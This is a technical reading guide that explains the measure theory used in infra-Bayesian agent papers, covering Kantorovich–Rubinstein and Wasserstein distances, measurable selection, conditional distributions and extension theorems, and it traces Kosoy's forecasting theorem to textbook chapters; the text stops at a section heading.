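The KR norm of mₙ is the largest of these values, so it tends to 0. But the integral of √x under mₙ is n · 1/n = 1 for every n. At n = 100, a mass of 100 and a mass of −100 are only 0.0001 apart. A 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most 0.0001 over that gap, while √x rises by 0.01.

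This contradicts the post's Proposition 1, which requires the map from (m, b) to m(f) + b to be continuous for every continuous function f with values in [0,1]. Under the KR metric, the map is not continuous for f(x) = √x. On signed measures, the only linear maps continuous in the KR norm are integrals of Lipschitz functions. The duality in the post needs all continuous functions, because an infradistribution assigns a value to every continuous payoff.

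A reader raised this objection in a comment, with the cube root of x as the counterexample. Its integral under the measures above is n^(1/3), which grows without limit. The reader also disputed the post's description of the signed measures as a Banach space under the KR norm, because the space is not complete. For example, take the series whose kth term is a point mass at 2⁻ᵏ minus a point mass at 2⁻ᵏ + 4⁻ᵏ. Its terms have KR norms of 4⁻ᵏ, so the partial sums form a Cauchy sequence. But a limit would need a mass of 1 at infinitely many points and −1 at infinitely many others, which no finite signed measure has.

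According to an edit note in the post, Appel removed Definition 1 because weak convergence "was the concept to use instead". The note includes no counterexample or credit to anyone. The comment disputes wording about the KR norm that is no longer in the post, so it must be older than the edit and may well have prompted it.

The old metric gave the right limits inside the cone of allowed pairs and went wrong only in the larger vector space, for a reason the same reader noticed. In the pairs (m, b) that Appel allows, b is at least the total negative mass of m, so a pair that contains mₙ has a constant of at least n, and these pairs can't converge. More generally, if allowed pairs converge in the KR metric, their constants are bounded, and so are their negative and positive masses. With bounded masses, we can approximate any continuous function by a Lipschitz function while changing every expectation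 only slightly, so KR convergence implies weak convergence.

### From measures to infradistributions

The members of an infradistribution include scaled measures, which can have different total masses. W₁ doesn't apply when the masses differ, because no plan can move a mass of 0.5 onto a mass of 0.9. OT Wiki's *1-Wasserstein Metric and Generalizations* describes a distance that also lets us add or remove mass, with a fixed penalty per unit. If the penalty is 1 for adding a unit, removing a unit, or moving a unit over distance 1, this distance is again a supremum over 1-Lipschitz functions, now restricted to values between −1 and 1. Two scaled point masses of 0.5 and 0.9 on the same destiny are then 0.4 apart.

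In *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, Vanessa and Diffractor extend KR distance to whole infradistributions. If ψ(f) and χ(f) are the worst-case values that two of them give to a payoff f, the distance is the supremum over f of

|ψ(f) − χ(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖),

where Lip(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f and ‖f‖ its largest absolute value. For ordinary probability measures this equals KR distance with test functions between −1 and 1.

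Appel later replaced ‖f‖ with ‖f‖², and a case with two outcomes x and y at distance 1 shows why. Let ψ(f) = f(x) and χₙ(f) = min(f(x), f(y) + n). χₙ also admits the outcome y, but adds n to the payoff there. For any given payoff, this makes no difference once n is large enough, so χₙ should converge to ψ. For the payoff that is M at x and −M at y, the two values differ by 2M − n when M > n/2, and the Lipschitz constant is 2M. The ratio (2M − n)/2M approaches 1 as M grows, so under the original formula the distance is 1 for every n. With the square, the ratio for M ≥ 2 is (2M − n)/M², which has its maximum, 1/n, at M = n, so the distance tends to 0 as n grows.

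This problem can't arise in the 2020 theory because payoffs there lie between 0 and 1.

### The names

Gaspard Monge posed the problem of moving earth in 1781. According to Wikipedia's *Wasserstein metric*, Leonid Kantorovich first defined the distance in a 1939 work on production planning, and Roland Dobrushin named it after Leonid Vaseršteĭn in 1970. Computer scientists call it the earth mover's distance, and statisticians call it the Mallows metric when the cost is the squared distance. The *Wasserstein metric* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics suggests that the historically correct name might be "Gini–Dall'Aglio–Kantorovich–Vasershtein–Mallows metric", but that name has not caught on.

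The different names often come with slightly different definitions. The table gives the distance between two point masses that are r apart.

| Distance | Test functions | r = 0.01 | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1, earth mover's | 1-Lipschitz | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| KR, as Gelb defines it | 1-Lipschitz, values in [−1,1] | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| Bounded-Lipschitz, as Dudley defines it | Lip(f) + ‖f‖ ≤ 1 | 0.00995 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
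| Total variation | measurable, values in [0,1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |

KR and Wasserstein-1 are equal for probability measures on any space whose points are at most 2 apart. On such a space, we can shift a 1-Lipschitz function by a constant so that its values lie between −1 and 1, and the shift doesn't change the difference between two expectations. Destinies are at most 1 apart, so the two distances are equal for probability measures on destinies. Dudley's distance is between half the KR distance and the full KR distance, so the same sequences converge under both. Some authors use "bounded-Lipschitz" for what Gelb calls KR.

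On an unbounded space, Wasserstein-1 convergence is stricter than weak convergence. For example, the measures on the real line with probability 1 − 1/n at 0 and 1/n at n converge weakly to the point mass at 0, and their KR distance to it is 2/n for n ≥ 2. Their Wasserstein-1 distance to it is always 1, because a mass of 1/n has to move a distance of n. By Villani's Theorem 6.9, measures with a finite mean distance from a fixed point converge in Wasserstein-1 exactly when they converge weakly and their mean distances converge to that of the limit. If the metric is bounded, the condition on mean distances holds automatically.

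The agent papers use only Wasserstein-1, but most of the geometry in Villani's book is about Wasserstein-2, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root.

### What to read

A reader who wants only to follow the agent papers can skip the optimal transport books. For destinies, it is enough to know the definition of KR distance, Gelb's short proof that it controls the expectation of every continuous function, and the inequality for the first T steps. For other compact metric spaces, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem replaces that inequality. It implies that every test function is within ε of one of finitely many, so weak convergence only has to be checked on those.

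In Villani's book, chapters 5 on duality (pages 51–92) and 6 on Wasserstein distances (pages 93–112) total 62 pages. Chapter 6 is the better place to start, with chapter 5 for reference. Chapter 1, at sixteen pages, is also useful for anyone who hasn't met couplings, the probabilists' name for transport plans. Parts II and III, roughly 550 pages, are about curvature and can be skipped.

Villani's book grew out of a 2005 summer school in Saint-Flour and is about six times as long as planned. He advises non-experts to skip the long proofs at first. He says that transport with a distance as the cost function, the Wasserstein-1 case, deserves fuller treatment than he gives it.

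His earlier *Topics in Optimal Transportation* (2003) has a counterpart to Theorem 6.9, and *A Duality-Based Proof of the Triangle Inequality* (2023) cites that counterpart as Theorem 7.12. Villani considers the two books complementary. The later one has more probability and geometry and less analysis and physics. Since Gelb cites the later book and the agent papers are about probability, there is little reason to look for the earlier one as well.

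Bogachev's *Measure Theory* is the better reference for infradistributions. Section 8.3 introduces the KR norm for signed measures, so it is the section to consult for questions like the one about √x. Dudley's *Real Analysis and Probability* suits readers who want weak convergence and its metrics in one course. Its Chapter 11 uses the bounded-Lipschitz metric for the main results and covers the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem separately.

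For duality alone, the lecture notes *Optimal Transport Theory* (2024) are probably the best of the short sources, because section 4.2 covers the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem and section 6 covers the Wasserstein distance. Chapon's *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory* (2025) is about twenty pages long and includes a worked discrete example, but its separate section on duality is for the quadratic cost, which is the cost used in Wasserstein-2. *Wasserstein Metrics* (2017) is a ten-page chapter in a Cambridge textbook on Polish spaces, for readers who plan to read Appel's later work.

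Peyré's *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) covers linear programming and other numerical methods alongside the theory, so it is the one to choose for computing distances between actual distributions. No proof in the agent papers depends on such a computation.

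## Measurable choice and conditioning: Kechris and Bogachev

Most readers of the agent papers don't need Kechris's book, at least at first. They need it when an observation can take a continuum of values and a proof requires updating on that observation or choosing something for each of its values. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) involves both, and its proof that the forecaster exists depends on two such choices.

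### When to skip this material

Suppose the sets of actions and observations are finite. If a history h has positive probability under μ, the conditional probability of an event B is μ(B and h)/μ(h). Cylinder sets are both open and closed, so if μₙ converges weakly to μ, the conditional measures given h also converge weakly.

Kosoy conditions a credal set on h by conditioning every measure in the set that gives h positive probability and then taking the closure. The result is convex, but a mixture of the conditional measures generally has different weights from the mixture of original measures that produces it. Suppose two measures give h the probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. To get an even mixture of their conditional measures, we condition the mixture that gives them weights 1/6 and 5/6, because 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.1 × 5/6.

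The closure is also needed, because conditioning a closed set can give a set that isn't closed. Let a be the probability that h occurs and seeds follow, and b the probability that h occurs and no seeds follow. The belief consisting of all pairs with b ≥ a² is closed and convex. The conditional probability of seeds is 0.909 at a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, and 0.990 at a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001. It can get as close to 1 as we like but can't equal 1. That would require b = 0, which forces a = 0 and gives h probability zero.

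Choosing actions is also easy in this setting, because a policy can pick a best action after each history separately. The resulting policy is measurable because there are only countably many histories, and every function on a countable set is measurable. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978) note in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* that countability assumptions remove all the measure-theoretic difficulties of control problems.

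The set of policies is uncountable even when actions and observations are finite. A proof that picks a worst measure for each policy and then averages over a randomly drawn policy therefore needs that pick to be measurable. This requirement is easy to miss, so it helps to check whether the object a choice depends on ranges over a countable set.

### An observation with a continuum of values

A lamp now stands in front of the bird. Its brightness x is uniform on [0,1], and a new Lever 4 gives seeds with probability x. Lever 2 still gives seeds with probability 0.5.

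Each exact brightness has probability zero, so if the lamp shows 0.3, the elementary formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 for the probability of seeds on Lever 4, although the answer should be 0.3. We therefore need a kernel that assigns a conditional measure to each x, and a theorem that such a kernel exists for every joint distribution.

The second difficulty concerns the policy. Let u(x) be the probability that the bird pulls Lever 4 when the brightness is x. Its expected loss is the integral over x of

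0.5 + u(x)(0.5 − x),

and this integral has no meaning unless u is measurable. Here the best policy is obvious. The bird pulls Lever 2 below 0.5 and Lever 4 above it, for an expected loss of 0.375, while a bird that ignores the lamp loses 0.5 whatever it does. The best u jumps from 0 to 1, so we can't ask for a continuous choice, but this one is measurable.

With finitely many actions, we can choose measurably by listing them in a fixed order and taking the first that attains the minimum. When the actions also form a continuum, it is no longer clear that the minimum itself is a measurable function of x.

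### Projections of Borel sets

The natural setting for these questions is a *standard Borel space*, a set with a σ-algebra that makes it isomorphic to a Polish space with its Borel sets. The definition keeps the σ-algebra and forgets the distances. Any two uncountable standard Borel spaces are isomorphic, so for questions of measurability alone, the interval [0,1], the real line and the space of destinies are the same space. (Control theorists say "Borel space" for a Borel subset of a Polish space that keeps its topology.)

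Let g(x, u) be a Borel function giving the loss from action u after observation x, and let J(x) be the infimum of g(x, u) over u. Then J(x) < c exactly when some u has g(x, u) < c, so the set of x with J(x) < c is the projection onto the x-axis of the Borel set of pairs (x, u) with g(x, u) < c.

In a 1905 paper, Henri Lebesgue wrongly took it as obvious that such a projection is Borel. Projection commutes with unions but not with intersections, even of a decreasing sequence of sets. For example, let Bₙ be the part of the plane where u > n. Each Bₙ projects onto the whole x-axis, but no point lies in every Bₙ, so the projection of their intersection is empty.

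Mikhail Suslin found the error and showed that projections of Borel sets, which he called *analytic sets*, are not always Borel. The theorem Lebesgue wanted to prove, about equations with exactly one solution for each x, was still true, as Srivastava recounts in *A Course on Borel Sets*. Nikolai Lusin later showed that a one-to-one Borel map sends Borel sets to Borel sets.

Lusin also gave an example that fits an agent's observations well. Suppose each observation is a positive integer, and consider the event that some infinite subsequence has each term dividing the next. For a fixed choice of positions, the divisibility requirement is countably many conditions on pairs of observations, so it defines a Borel set. The event is the union of these sets over uncountably many choices of positions, and it is analytic but not Borel.

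In control theory, Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, derives the same failure for J. (His example takes g to be 1 on a Borel set with a non-Borel projection and 0 elsewhere. The values should be the other way round, so that J(x) is 0 exactly when x is in the projection.)

### Universally measurable sets

We can still integrate J. A set E is *universally measurable* if, for every Borel probability measure p, there are Borel sets A ⊆ E ⊆ B with p(B \ A) = 0. Analytic sets and their complements are universally measurable. The space ΔX stays the same, because the probability of E must equal p(A), so each p extends uniquely to the σ-algebra of universally measurable sets.

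Lusin's event shows how this works. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the Borel event "some number appears infinitely often" has probability 1. Lusin's event contains this Borel event because every number divides itself, so it also has probability 1.

The two Borel sets can depend on p. This makes the definition suitable for credal sets, where a single event must have a probability under many measures at once. Completing the Borel sets for one measure would not be enough. For example, the Cantor set has length zero, so the completion with respect to length contains all its subsets. But if a point of the Cantor set is chosen by coin flips, the distribution of that point gives the set probability 1, and some of those subsets have no well-defined probability under this distribution.

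For functions, the right class is slightly narrower. A function h is *lower semianalytic* if the set where h < c is analytic for every c. The infimum of such a function over one variable is again lower semianalytic, because projections of analytic sets are analytic. Bertsekas shows that its expectation under a Borel kernel is also lower semianalytic if the function is bounded above or below. A control problem that alternates between minimising and averaging therefore stays within the class for any finite number of steps.

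An infra-Bayesian agent also takes the maximum of its loss over a credal set, and the resulting function can fall outside the class. If the loss is only Borel in all the variables, the set where the worst case exceeds a constant c is analytic, and the set where it doesn't is the complement of an analytic set. Minimising over actions then projects such complements, and the projections need not be universally measurable. Whether all of them are even Lebesgue measurable can't be settled from the usual axioms of set theory.

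Compactness avoids the problem. If the set of measures is compact and the loss is continuous, the worst case is continuous by Berge's theorem. A weaker assumption also works, since a Borel set in the plane with compact vertical sections has a Borel projection. Bertsekas finds continuity assumptions restrictive and prefers universally measurable models, which need few assumptions. But for agents that face a worst case, I expect it is better to check compactness first, since it usually already holds in the papers on destinies.

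### Two selection theorems

A *measurable selection* is a measurable function that assigns a suitable u(x) to each x. Two theorems cover nearly all uses.

The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem concerns a correspondence φ from a measurable space to a Polish space Y. It assumes that each φ(x) is nonempty and closed, and that for every open set U in Y, the set of x for which φ(x) meets U is measurable. Then φ has a measurable selection. The proof is a sequence of improving guesses:

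1. List a countable dense set of points y₁, y₂, … in Y.
2. For the first guess, take the first point on the list at distance less than 1/2 from φ(x).
3. For guess k, take the first point on the list that is less than 2⁻ᵏ from φ(x) and less than 2⁻ᵏ⁺¹ from the previous guess. The previous guess was less than 2⁻ᵏ⁺¹ from φ(x), so such a point exists.
4. The guesses converge, and their limit lies in φ(x) because φ(x) is closed.

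Each guess takes countably many values, and the assumption on open sets makes it measurable. A limit of measurable functions is measurable.

The selection theorem settles the case of the randomly drawn policy. By Berge's theorem, the worst measures for a policy π form a nonempty compact set that varies upper hemicontinuously with π, so the policies whose set of worst measures intersects a given closed set form a closed set. Every open set in a metric space is a countable union of closed sets, so the policies whose set of worst measures intersects a given open set form a Borel set, as the selection theorem requires. We can therefore choose a worst measure for each policy as a Borel measurable function of the policy.

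The Jankov–von Neumann theorem drops the condition that the values are closed. Let P be a Borel, or even analytic, set of pairs (x, u) in a product of two standard Borel spaces. Then some universally measurable function assigns to each x in the projection of P a u with (x, u) in P. The proof represents the points of P by infinite sequences of whole numbers and, for each x, takes the smallest possible first number, then the smallest possible second number given the first, and so on. The resulting function may not be Borel. If only one measure matters, we can make it Borel by ignoring a set of probability zero, but usually no single null set works for every measure in a credal set.

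Control papers use a selection mainly to exchange a minimum and an expectation:

inf over policies u of E[g(x, u(x))] = E[inf over actions a of g(x, a)].

The left side can't be smaller, since no policy beats the best action at any x. For the opposite inequality, selecting an action within ε of the infimum for each x gives a policy within ε of the right side. In the lamp example both sides are 0.375. The selection theorem in Bertsekas gives a universally measurable policy that attains the minimum wherever some action does. Elsewhere, if the infimum is finite, the policy comes within ε of it. Dynamic programming repeats the exchange at each step, working backwards from the last decision.

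### What to read on selection

Kechris covers all of this in about 70 pages, scattered over the first 227. The page numbers below are from the 1995 edition.

| Topic | Read | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Trees and Polish spaces | 2.A–2.D (5–9), 3 and 4 (13–28), 7.E (38) | Baire category, Polish groups |
| Standard Borel spaces | 10 and 11 (65–72), 12.A–12.D (73–77), 13.A (82–83) | Borel groups, section 16 |
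| Analytic sets | 14 (85–88), 15.A–15.B (89–91), 29.B (226–227) | the rest of chapter III |
| Measures | 17 (103–119) | – |
| Uniformization | 18.A–18.C (120–127) | 18.D, sections 19–24 |

Set theorists call selection *uniformization*. Chapters IV and V, on complements of analytic sets and the hierarchy above them, can also wait. Anyone who already knows about compact spaces and ΔX can skim sections 3, 4 and 17, which leaves fewer than 40 pages to read closely.

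Two results are easy to miss because of the order of Kechris's book. The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem is in section 12.D, under the heading "An Application to Selectors", rather than with the other selection theorems in section 18. The Jankov–von Neumann theorem in 18.A gives a function measurable for the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. This function is also universally measurable, but that follows from the measurability of analytic sets, which comes later, in 29.B.

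Srivastava is easier to learn from. The book assumes only naive set theory, general topology and some analysis and algebra, and it avoids games and forcing, two of the subject's more advanced techniques. Its intended readers include undergraduates and mathematicians who need selections for their own work. Sections 2.2 and 2.3, chapter 3 up to section 3.4, and sections 4.1 and 4.3 prepare for chapter 5, where the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem begins on page 189 and von Neumann's on page 198. Srivastava later uses many of the exercises as proved theorems, so skipping them is risky.

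Chapter 18 of Aliprantis and Border is the natural choice for readers who have just finished chapter 17. It contains the measurable maximum theorem (Theorem 18.19 in the third edition), a counterpart of Berge's theorem. If the payoff is continuous in the action and measurable in the observation, and the available actions form nonempty compact sets that vary measurably, then the maximum is measurable and a best action can be chosen measurably. This theorem would cover most selections in the compact theory.

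For problems without compactness, the best source is chapter 7 of Bertsekas and Shreve's *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978), which they wrote for this purpose. Bertsekas's later appendix is a guide to that chapter. It works through a two-stage control problem in about a dozen pages and cites the results whose proofs the reader will need: Proposition 7.47 for partial minimisation, Proposition 7.50 for selection, and Corollary 7.42.1 for the measurability of analytic sets. In the book itself, chapter 8 applies the theory to problems with finitely many steps, and Appendix C covers the Hausdorff metric. Athena Scientific republished the book in 1996, and a scan is free to download.

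Chapter 6 of Bogachev's *Measure Theory* has a section on measurable choice (6.9, pages 33–42 of volume 2), but it is a poor place to begin. In the preface, Bogachev (2007) describes the chapter as a "compendium of results" to consult when later chapters require it.

### Conditional distributions

Let μ be a probability measure on a Polish space X, and let π be a Borel map from X to a Polish space Y, such as the map from a destiny to its first observation. By the *disintegration theorem*, there is a kernel y ↦ μ_y such that, for almost every y, μ_y gives probability 1 to the set of points that π sends to y, and averaging μ_y over the distribution of y gives back μ. Any two such kernels agree for almost every y.

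The proof shows why the spaces have to be standard Borel. Suppose the quantity we want to predict lies in [0,1]. For each rational number q, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives the conditional probability F_q(y) that the quantity is at most q, up to a null set of values y. Because there are countably many rationals, the values y for which F_q(y) ever decreases as q increases form a null set, and we can discard them. For each remaining y, the numbers F_q(y) determine a distribution function and hence a measure. Every standard Borel space is isomorphic to a Borel subset of [0,1], so the same argument works there. On a general measurable space, there may be no countable list of events that determines the measure, and a union of uncountably many null sets need not be null.

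In the lamp example, Lever 4 gives seeds with probability y under μ_y. We could change this probability to anything at y = 0.3 and the kernel would still satisfy the theorem. We can fix the value by conditioning on brightness between 0.3 − r and 0.3 + r and letting r shrink to 0, which gives 0.3. Kosoy proves that such limits give the conditional measure for almost every y when y ranges over a compact set in Euclidean space and π is continuous on a compact space.

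The shape of the shrinking sets matters, however. Suppose we choose a point (s, t) uniformly from the unit square and condition on s = t. If we read this as "s − t is nearly 0", the point becomes uniform on the diagonal and the mean of t is 1/2. If we read it as "s/t is nearly 1", the allowed strip is wider for larger t, so the density of t is 2t and its mean is 2/3. An event of probability zero therefore doesn't determine a conditional distribution unless we also specify which variable we observed, here s − t or s/t.

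Credal sets make the ambiguity worse. Suppose that, for each brightness t, the belief contains a measure under which the lamp always shows t. At y = 0.3, the conditional measure is arbitrary for all of these except the one with t = 0.3. Each measure has its own null set, and together the null sets cover the whole interval. So we can't define the updated belief by conditioning every measure at a point, as we could for finite histories.

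Terminology varies. Kosoy calls the kernel a regular conditional probability and obtains it from the disintegration theorem. *Splitting of Liftings in Product Spaces II* (2026) uses "disintegration" for a more general object, in which each μ_y may have its own σ-algebra, and reserves "regular conditional probability" for the case where all the μ_y share the same σ-algebra.

### From kernels to a measure on destinies

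Disintegration splits a joint measure into kernels. To define μ^π when observations are continuous, we must do the reverse and combine infinitely many kernels into one measure on destinies. Two theorems construct measures of this kind, and textbooks often mention them together.

Kolmogorov's extension theorem gives a probability measure on infinite sequences from the joint distributions of the first n coordinates, for every n. If the coordinates lie in standard Borel spaces and the distributions are consistent, meaning that each is the marginal of the next, then exactly one such measure has them as its marginals.

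The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem constructs a measure on infinite sequences from a distribution for the first coordinate and, for each n, a kernel from the first n coordinates to the next. This measure is the only one consistent with that distribution and those kernels. The coordinates may lie in any measurable spaces.

The proof of countable additivity uses the kernels in place of the topology. We take a shrinking sequence of events C₁, C₂, …, each of which depends on finitely many coordinates, and suppose that all have probability at least ε > 0. We then have to find a sequence of coordinates that belongs to every Cₙ.

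1. For each first coordinate x₀, the kernels determine the conditional probability of Cₙ. It decreases as n grows, and its average over x₀ is always at least ε.
2. By dominated convergence, the average of the limit is also at least ε. So for some x₀ the conditional probability of every Cₙ is at least ε.
3. With x₀ fixed, the same argument gives a suitable x₁, then x₂, and so on.
4. Once we have fixed all the coordinates on which Cₙ depends, its conditional probability is 0 or 1. It is at least ε, so it is 1, and the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … belongs to Cₙ.

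Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't assume kernels, so its proof can't use them to choose x₀. The usual proof instead approximates the events from inside by compact sets and uses compactness to find a common point. Without a topological assumption, the theorem is false. For a counterexample, take a decreasing sequence of nonmeasurable subsets X₁, X₂, … of [0,1], each with outer measure 1, whose intersection is empty. For each n, let the first n coordinates all equal a point t drawn "uniformly" from Xₙ. These distributions are consistent. A measure on infinite sequences that extended them would have to give probability 1 to sequences of the form t, t, t, …, but no such sequence exists, because the nth coordinate must lie in Xₙ and no t lies in every Xₙ. This example also has no kernel from the first n coordinates to the next, because the next coordinate would have to equal t, which may not belong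 to Xₙ₊₁.

On standard Borel spaces, the disintegration theorem turns consistent distributions into kernels, so Kolmogorov's extension theorem for sequences follows from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Kolmogorov's theorem also covers uncountably many coordinates, as in continuous time. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is better suited to a learning agent in discrete time, because the policy and environment are already kernels.

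Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* is the best place to see this in use. Chapter 3 states the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, and chapter 4 uses it to build the measure on histories from a policy and a bandit. Olav Kallenberg's *Foundations of Modern Probability* gives full proofs of the measure theory. Its chapter "Conditioning and Disintegration" (chapter 6 in the 2002 second edition, chapter 8 in the 2021 third) covers conditional distributions and both extension theorems in under twenty pages. Kallenberg is terse, and a first-time reader will probably have to work through every line on paper.

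Rick Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* is gentler. In the fifth edition (2019), section 4.1 covers conditional expectation and regular conditional probabilities, and the appendix proves Kolmogorov's theorem. Durrett calls standard Borel spaces "nice" and uses Kolmogorov's theorem to construct Markov chains from kernels on them. The fourth edition, which Kosoy cites, covers conditional expectation in chapter 5. The lecture notes *Conditioning* (2013) are a shorter introduction, going from the discrete case through conditional expectation to conditional measures in about fourteen pages.

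Bogachev is the most thorough of these sources on conditioning. In volume 2, section 10.4 (pages 356–370) covers regular conditional measures, section 10.6 covers disintegrations, and section 10.7 covers kernels, which he calls transition measures. Kolmogorov's theorem is in section 7.7. Section 3.5 of volume 1 treats infinite products, the special case of Ionescu-Tulcea in which no kernel depends on the past. Volume 2 assumes a course in functional analysis with some general topology. Its extra generality is useful mainly on spaces that are not standard Borel, and none of the agent papers discussed here uses such a space.

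## One forecasting theorem traced to its textbook chapters

The proof in Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* combines conditioning, fixed points, separation, measurable selection and KR distance, so it is a good paper to read alongside the five books. The reference list is little help in finding the chapters, because the proof cites only Durrett's probability textbook and one economics paper for its named theorems and names the others without a citation.

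### What the theorem says

A forecaster sees one observation at a time and takes no actions, so a destiny here is an infinite sequence of observations, each from a compact metric space. After every history, the forecaster announces a probability measure on destinies that gives probability 1 to the destinies that begin with that history. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of measures on destinies, like a credal set except that it doesn't have to be closed.

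Kosoy's main example is a sequence of bits, numbered from 0, in which every odd-numbered bit copies the one before. The even-numbered bits can follow any rule, including one that is far too complex to learn or one that depends on the forecasts. The incomplete model contains every measure under which the copying happens with probability 1.

By the theorem, any countable list of incomplete models has a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, whatever the true measure is, to every model on the list that contains it. Convergence here means that, with probability 1, the KR distance from the forecast to the model updated on the history tends to 0.

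When single observations have probability zero, we can't condition every measure at a point, so Kosoy updates a model through a *regular upper bound*. This is a correspondence with a closed graph that maps histories to convex sets of measures. For each measure in the model and almost every history, the set must contain the measure conditioned on that history. The set of all measures always qualifies but makes the theorem trivial, and tighter bounds give stronger results. For the copying model, a suitable bound maps each history to a set containing every measure that begins with that history and copies from then on.

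The metric on destinies must also change over time. With a fixed metric, any two measures that agree on a long history would be close together, so every forecaster would pass the test. In the example, Kosoy uses a new metric at each time n, in which two destinies that first differ at step m are 2^(n−m) apart. A difference in the next observation then always counts as distance 1.

Suppose the forecast at an even time is within ε of the copying model in Kosoy's KR distance, which, like Dudley's version, uses test functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. A mismatch in the pair j places after the next one has probability 0 under the model, and its indicator function has Lipschitz constant 2^(2j+1), so the forecast gives it probability at most (1 + 2^(2j+1))ε. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0003 for the next pair and about 0.2 for the pair five places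 later. The forecast becomes reliable at any fixed distance ahead, but not at all distances at once. Bayesian forecasts can converge in total variation, which covers all distances, but they need a prior that fits the whole environment.

Incomplete models can also involve probabilities. One of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations, each with probability at least 0.1 at every step. This describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading with probability 0.3.

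### A forecast that no bet can beat

The proof has gamblers bet against the forecaster, much as traders bet against a market in the work of Garrabrant and colleagues on logical induction. A bet is a continuous function β(μ, x) of the forecast μ and the destiny x, and it pays

β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)].

Its expected payoff is zero if the forecast is right.

For example, let p be the forecast probability that the next bit copies the previous one. A gambler buys 1 − p of a ticket that costs p and pays 1 if the bit copies. The gambler gains (1 − p)² if it does and loses p(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the second bit of every pair copies the first, a forecaster who always announces 0.7 loses 0.09 per pair, or 90 over a thousand pairs.

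By Lemma A.1, every bet has a forecast that makes it unwinnable. We need a measure μ with all its mass on the destinies where β(μ, ·) is largest. The average of β under μ then equals its maximum, so no destiny gives a positive payoff. In the example, this forecast is p = 1.

To find μ in general, we map each measure μ to the set of measures ν that put all their mass on the maxima of β(μ, ·). These sets are convex and nonempty. The map's graph is closed because ν belongs to the set exactly when E_ν[β(μ, ·)] equals the maximum of β(μ, ·), and both quantities are continuous in μ and ν. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem then gives a μ that belongs to its own set.

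The lemma fails for discontinuous bets. Suppose a gambler stakes 1 on a copy when p is below ½, and 1 against a copy otherwise. Whatever p the forecaster announces, one of the two outcomes pays the gambler at least ½.

Lemma A.2 gives the unwinnable forecast as a measurable function of the history and the bet. We can get such a function from the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem. We can check the theorem's condition on open sets much as we did when choosing a worst measure for each policy, because projecting a closed set along the compact space of forecasts gives a closed set.

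### Merging the gamblers

Lemma A.1 handles one bet at a time, so Kosoy merges countably many gamblers into one. One gambler's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited winnings, so the proof shrinks each gambler's bets to keep its total loss within a budget b. The version with budget b gets the weight 1/b³, for b = 1, 2, 3, …, and gambler k, counting from 0, gets the weight 1/(k + 1)². The weighted losses then total at most (π²/6)², or about 2.71. The merged gambler never makes a profit, so no single gambler's weighted winnings can exceed 2.71.

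If the gambler who bets on copying is number 1 on the list, the weight is 1/4 and the winnings stay below 11. Each copied pair with a forecast below 0.9 adds more than 0.01 to the winnings, so the forecaster makes such a forecast fewer than 1,100 times.

This step requires only convergent series, but the printed proof has a gap. Gambler k joins the merged bet only in round k, while the calculation counts winnings and losses from round 0. A gambler with a budget of 1 could double the money in every round before joining and lose everything afterwards. The merged bet would then include a loss of about 2^k from gambler k, and the sum of 2^k/(k + 1)² over all k diverges. We can repair the proof by starting gambler k's account in round k and imposing the budget from there. Skipping the first k rounds changes a gambler's winnings by a finite amount, so it doesn't affect whether they are bounded.

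### Martingales and optional stopping

Theorem B.1 shows that a gambler with good bets would win without limit if the forecasts didn't improve. Kosoy calls a betting strategy *prudent* if every bet's expected profit under the true measure is at least a fixed fraction α of the bet's size, which is the gap between its highest and lowest payoff.

A gambler with many open bets could face unlimited possible losses, and the merged forecaster's guarantee doesn't cover that case. Kosoy's gambler therefore makes a new bet only when the total value of earlier bets can still vary by at most 1. The wait always ends, because a continuous function of the destiny can vary less and less as the history grows.

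The proof then has four steps:

1. Take the gambler's winnings and subtract α times the total size of the bets so far. Up to a bounded correction for bets that are still open, the result is a *submartingale*, a process whose expected next value is never below its current value.
2. Look at this process only at the moments when the total size of the bets has grown by another unit. By the optional stopping theorem, it is still a submartingale.
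3. By Azuma's inequality, the probability that it has fallen by more than k^(3/4) at the kth of these moments is at most e^(−c√k) for some c > 0. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many such falls occur.
4. At the kth moment, the bets add up to at least k. From some point on, the winnings are therefore at least αk − k^(3/4), up to a constant. With α = 0.1, this is positive once k exceeds 10,000, and it grows without limit.

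The forecaster keeps the winnings bounded, so with probability 1 the total size of the bets is finite and their expected profits tend to 0. (In step 3, the printed bound of 3 on the change between two moments should be 3 + 2α, which affects only the constant c.)

The bets may never add up to another unit, so the next moment may never come. The simplest version of optional stopping, which covers only bounded times, is therefore not enough. Kosoy uses a version for *uniformly integrable* submartingales, meaning that a single cutoff can be chosen for all times so that values beyond it contribute as little as desired to the expectation. In *Unit 9*, Zhou derives a basic form of this version from the bounded case in a few lines, then moves on to a stronger one.

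Kosoy cites Theorem 5.4.7 in the fourth edition of Durrett's book. The number is probably a misprint, because Roch, in *Notes 18*, refers readers to section 5.7 of that edition for optional sampling, another name for optional stopping. In the fifth edition, the subject is in section 4.8, which the lecture notes *4.8. Optional stopping theorem* (2021) follow.

### A bet against every wrong forecast

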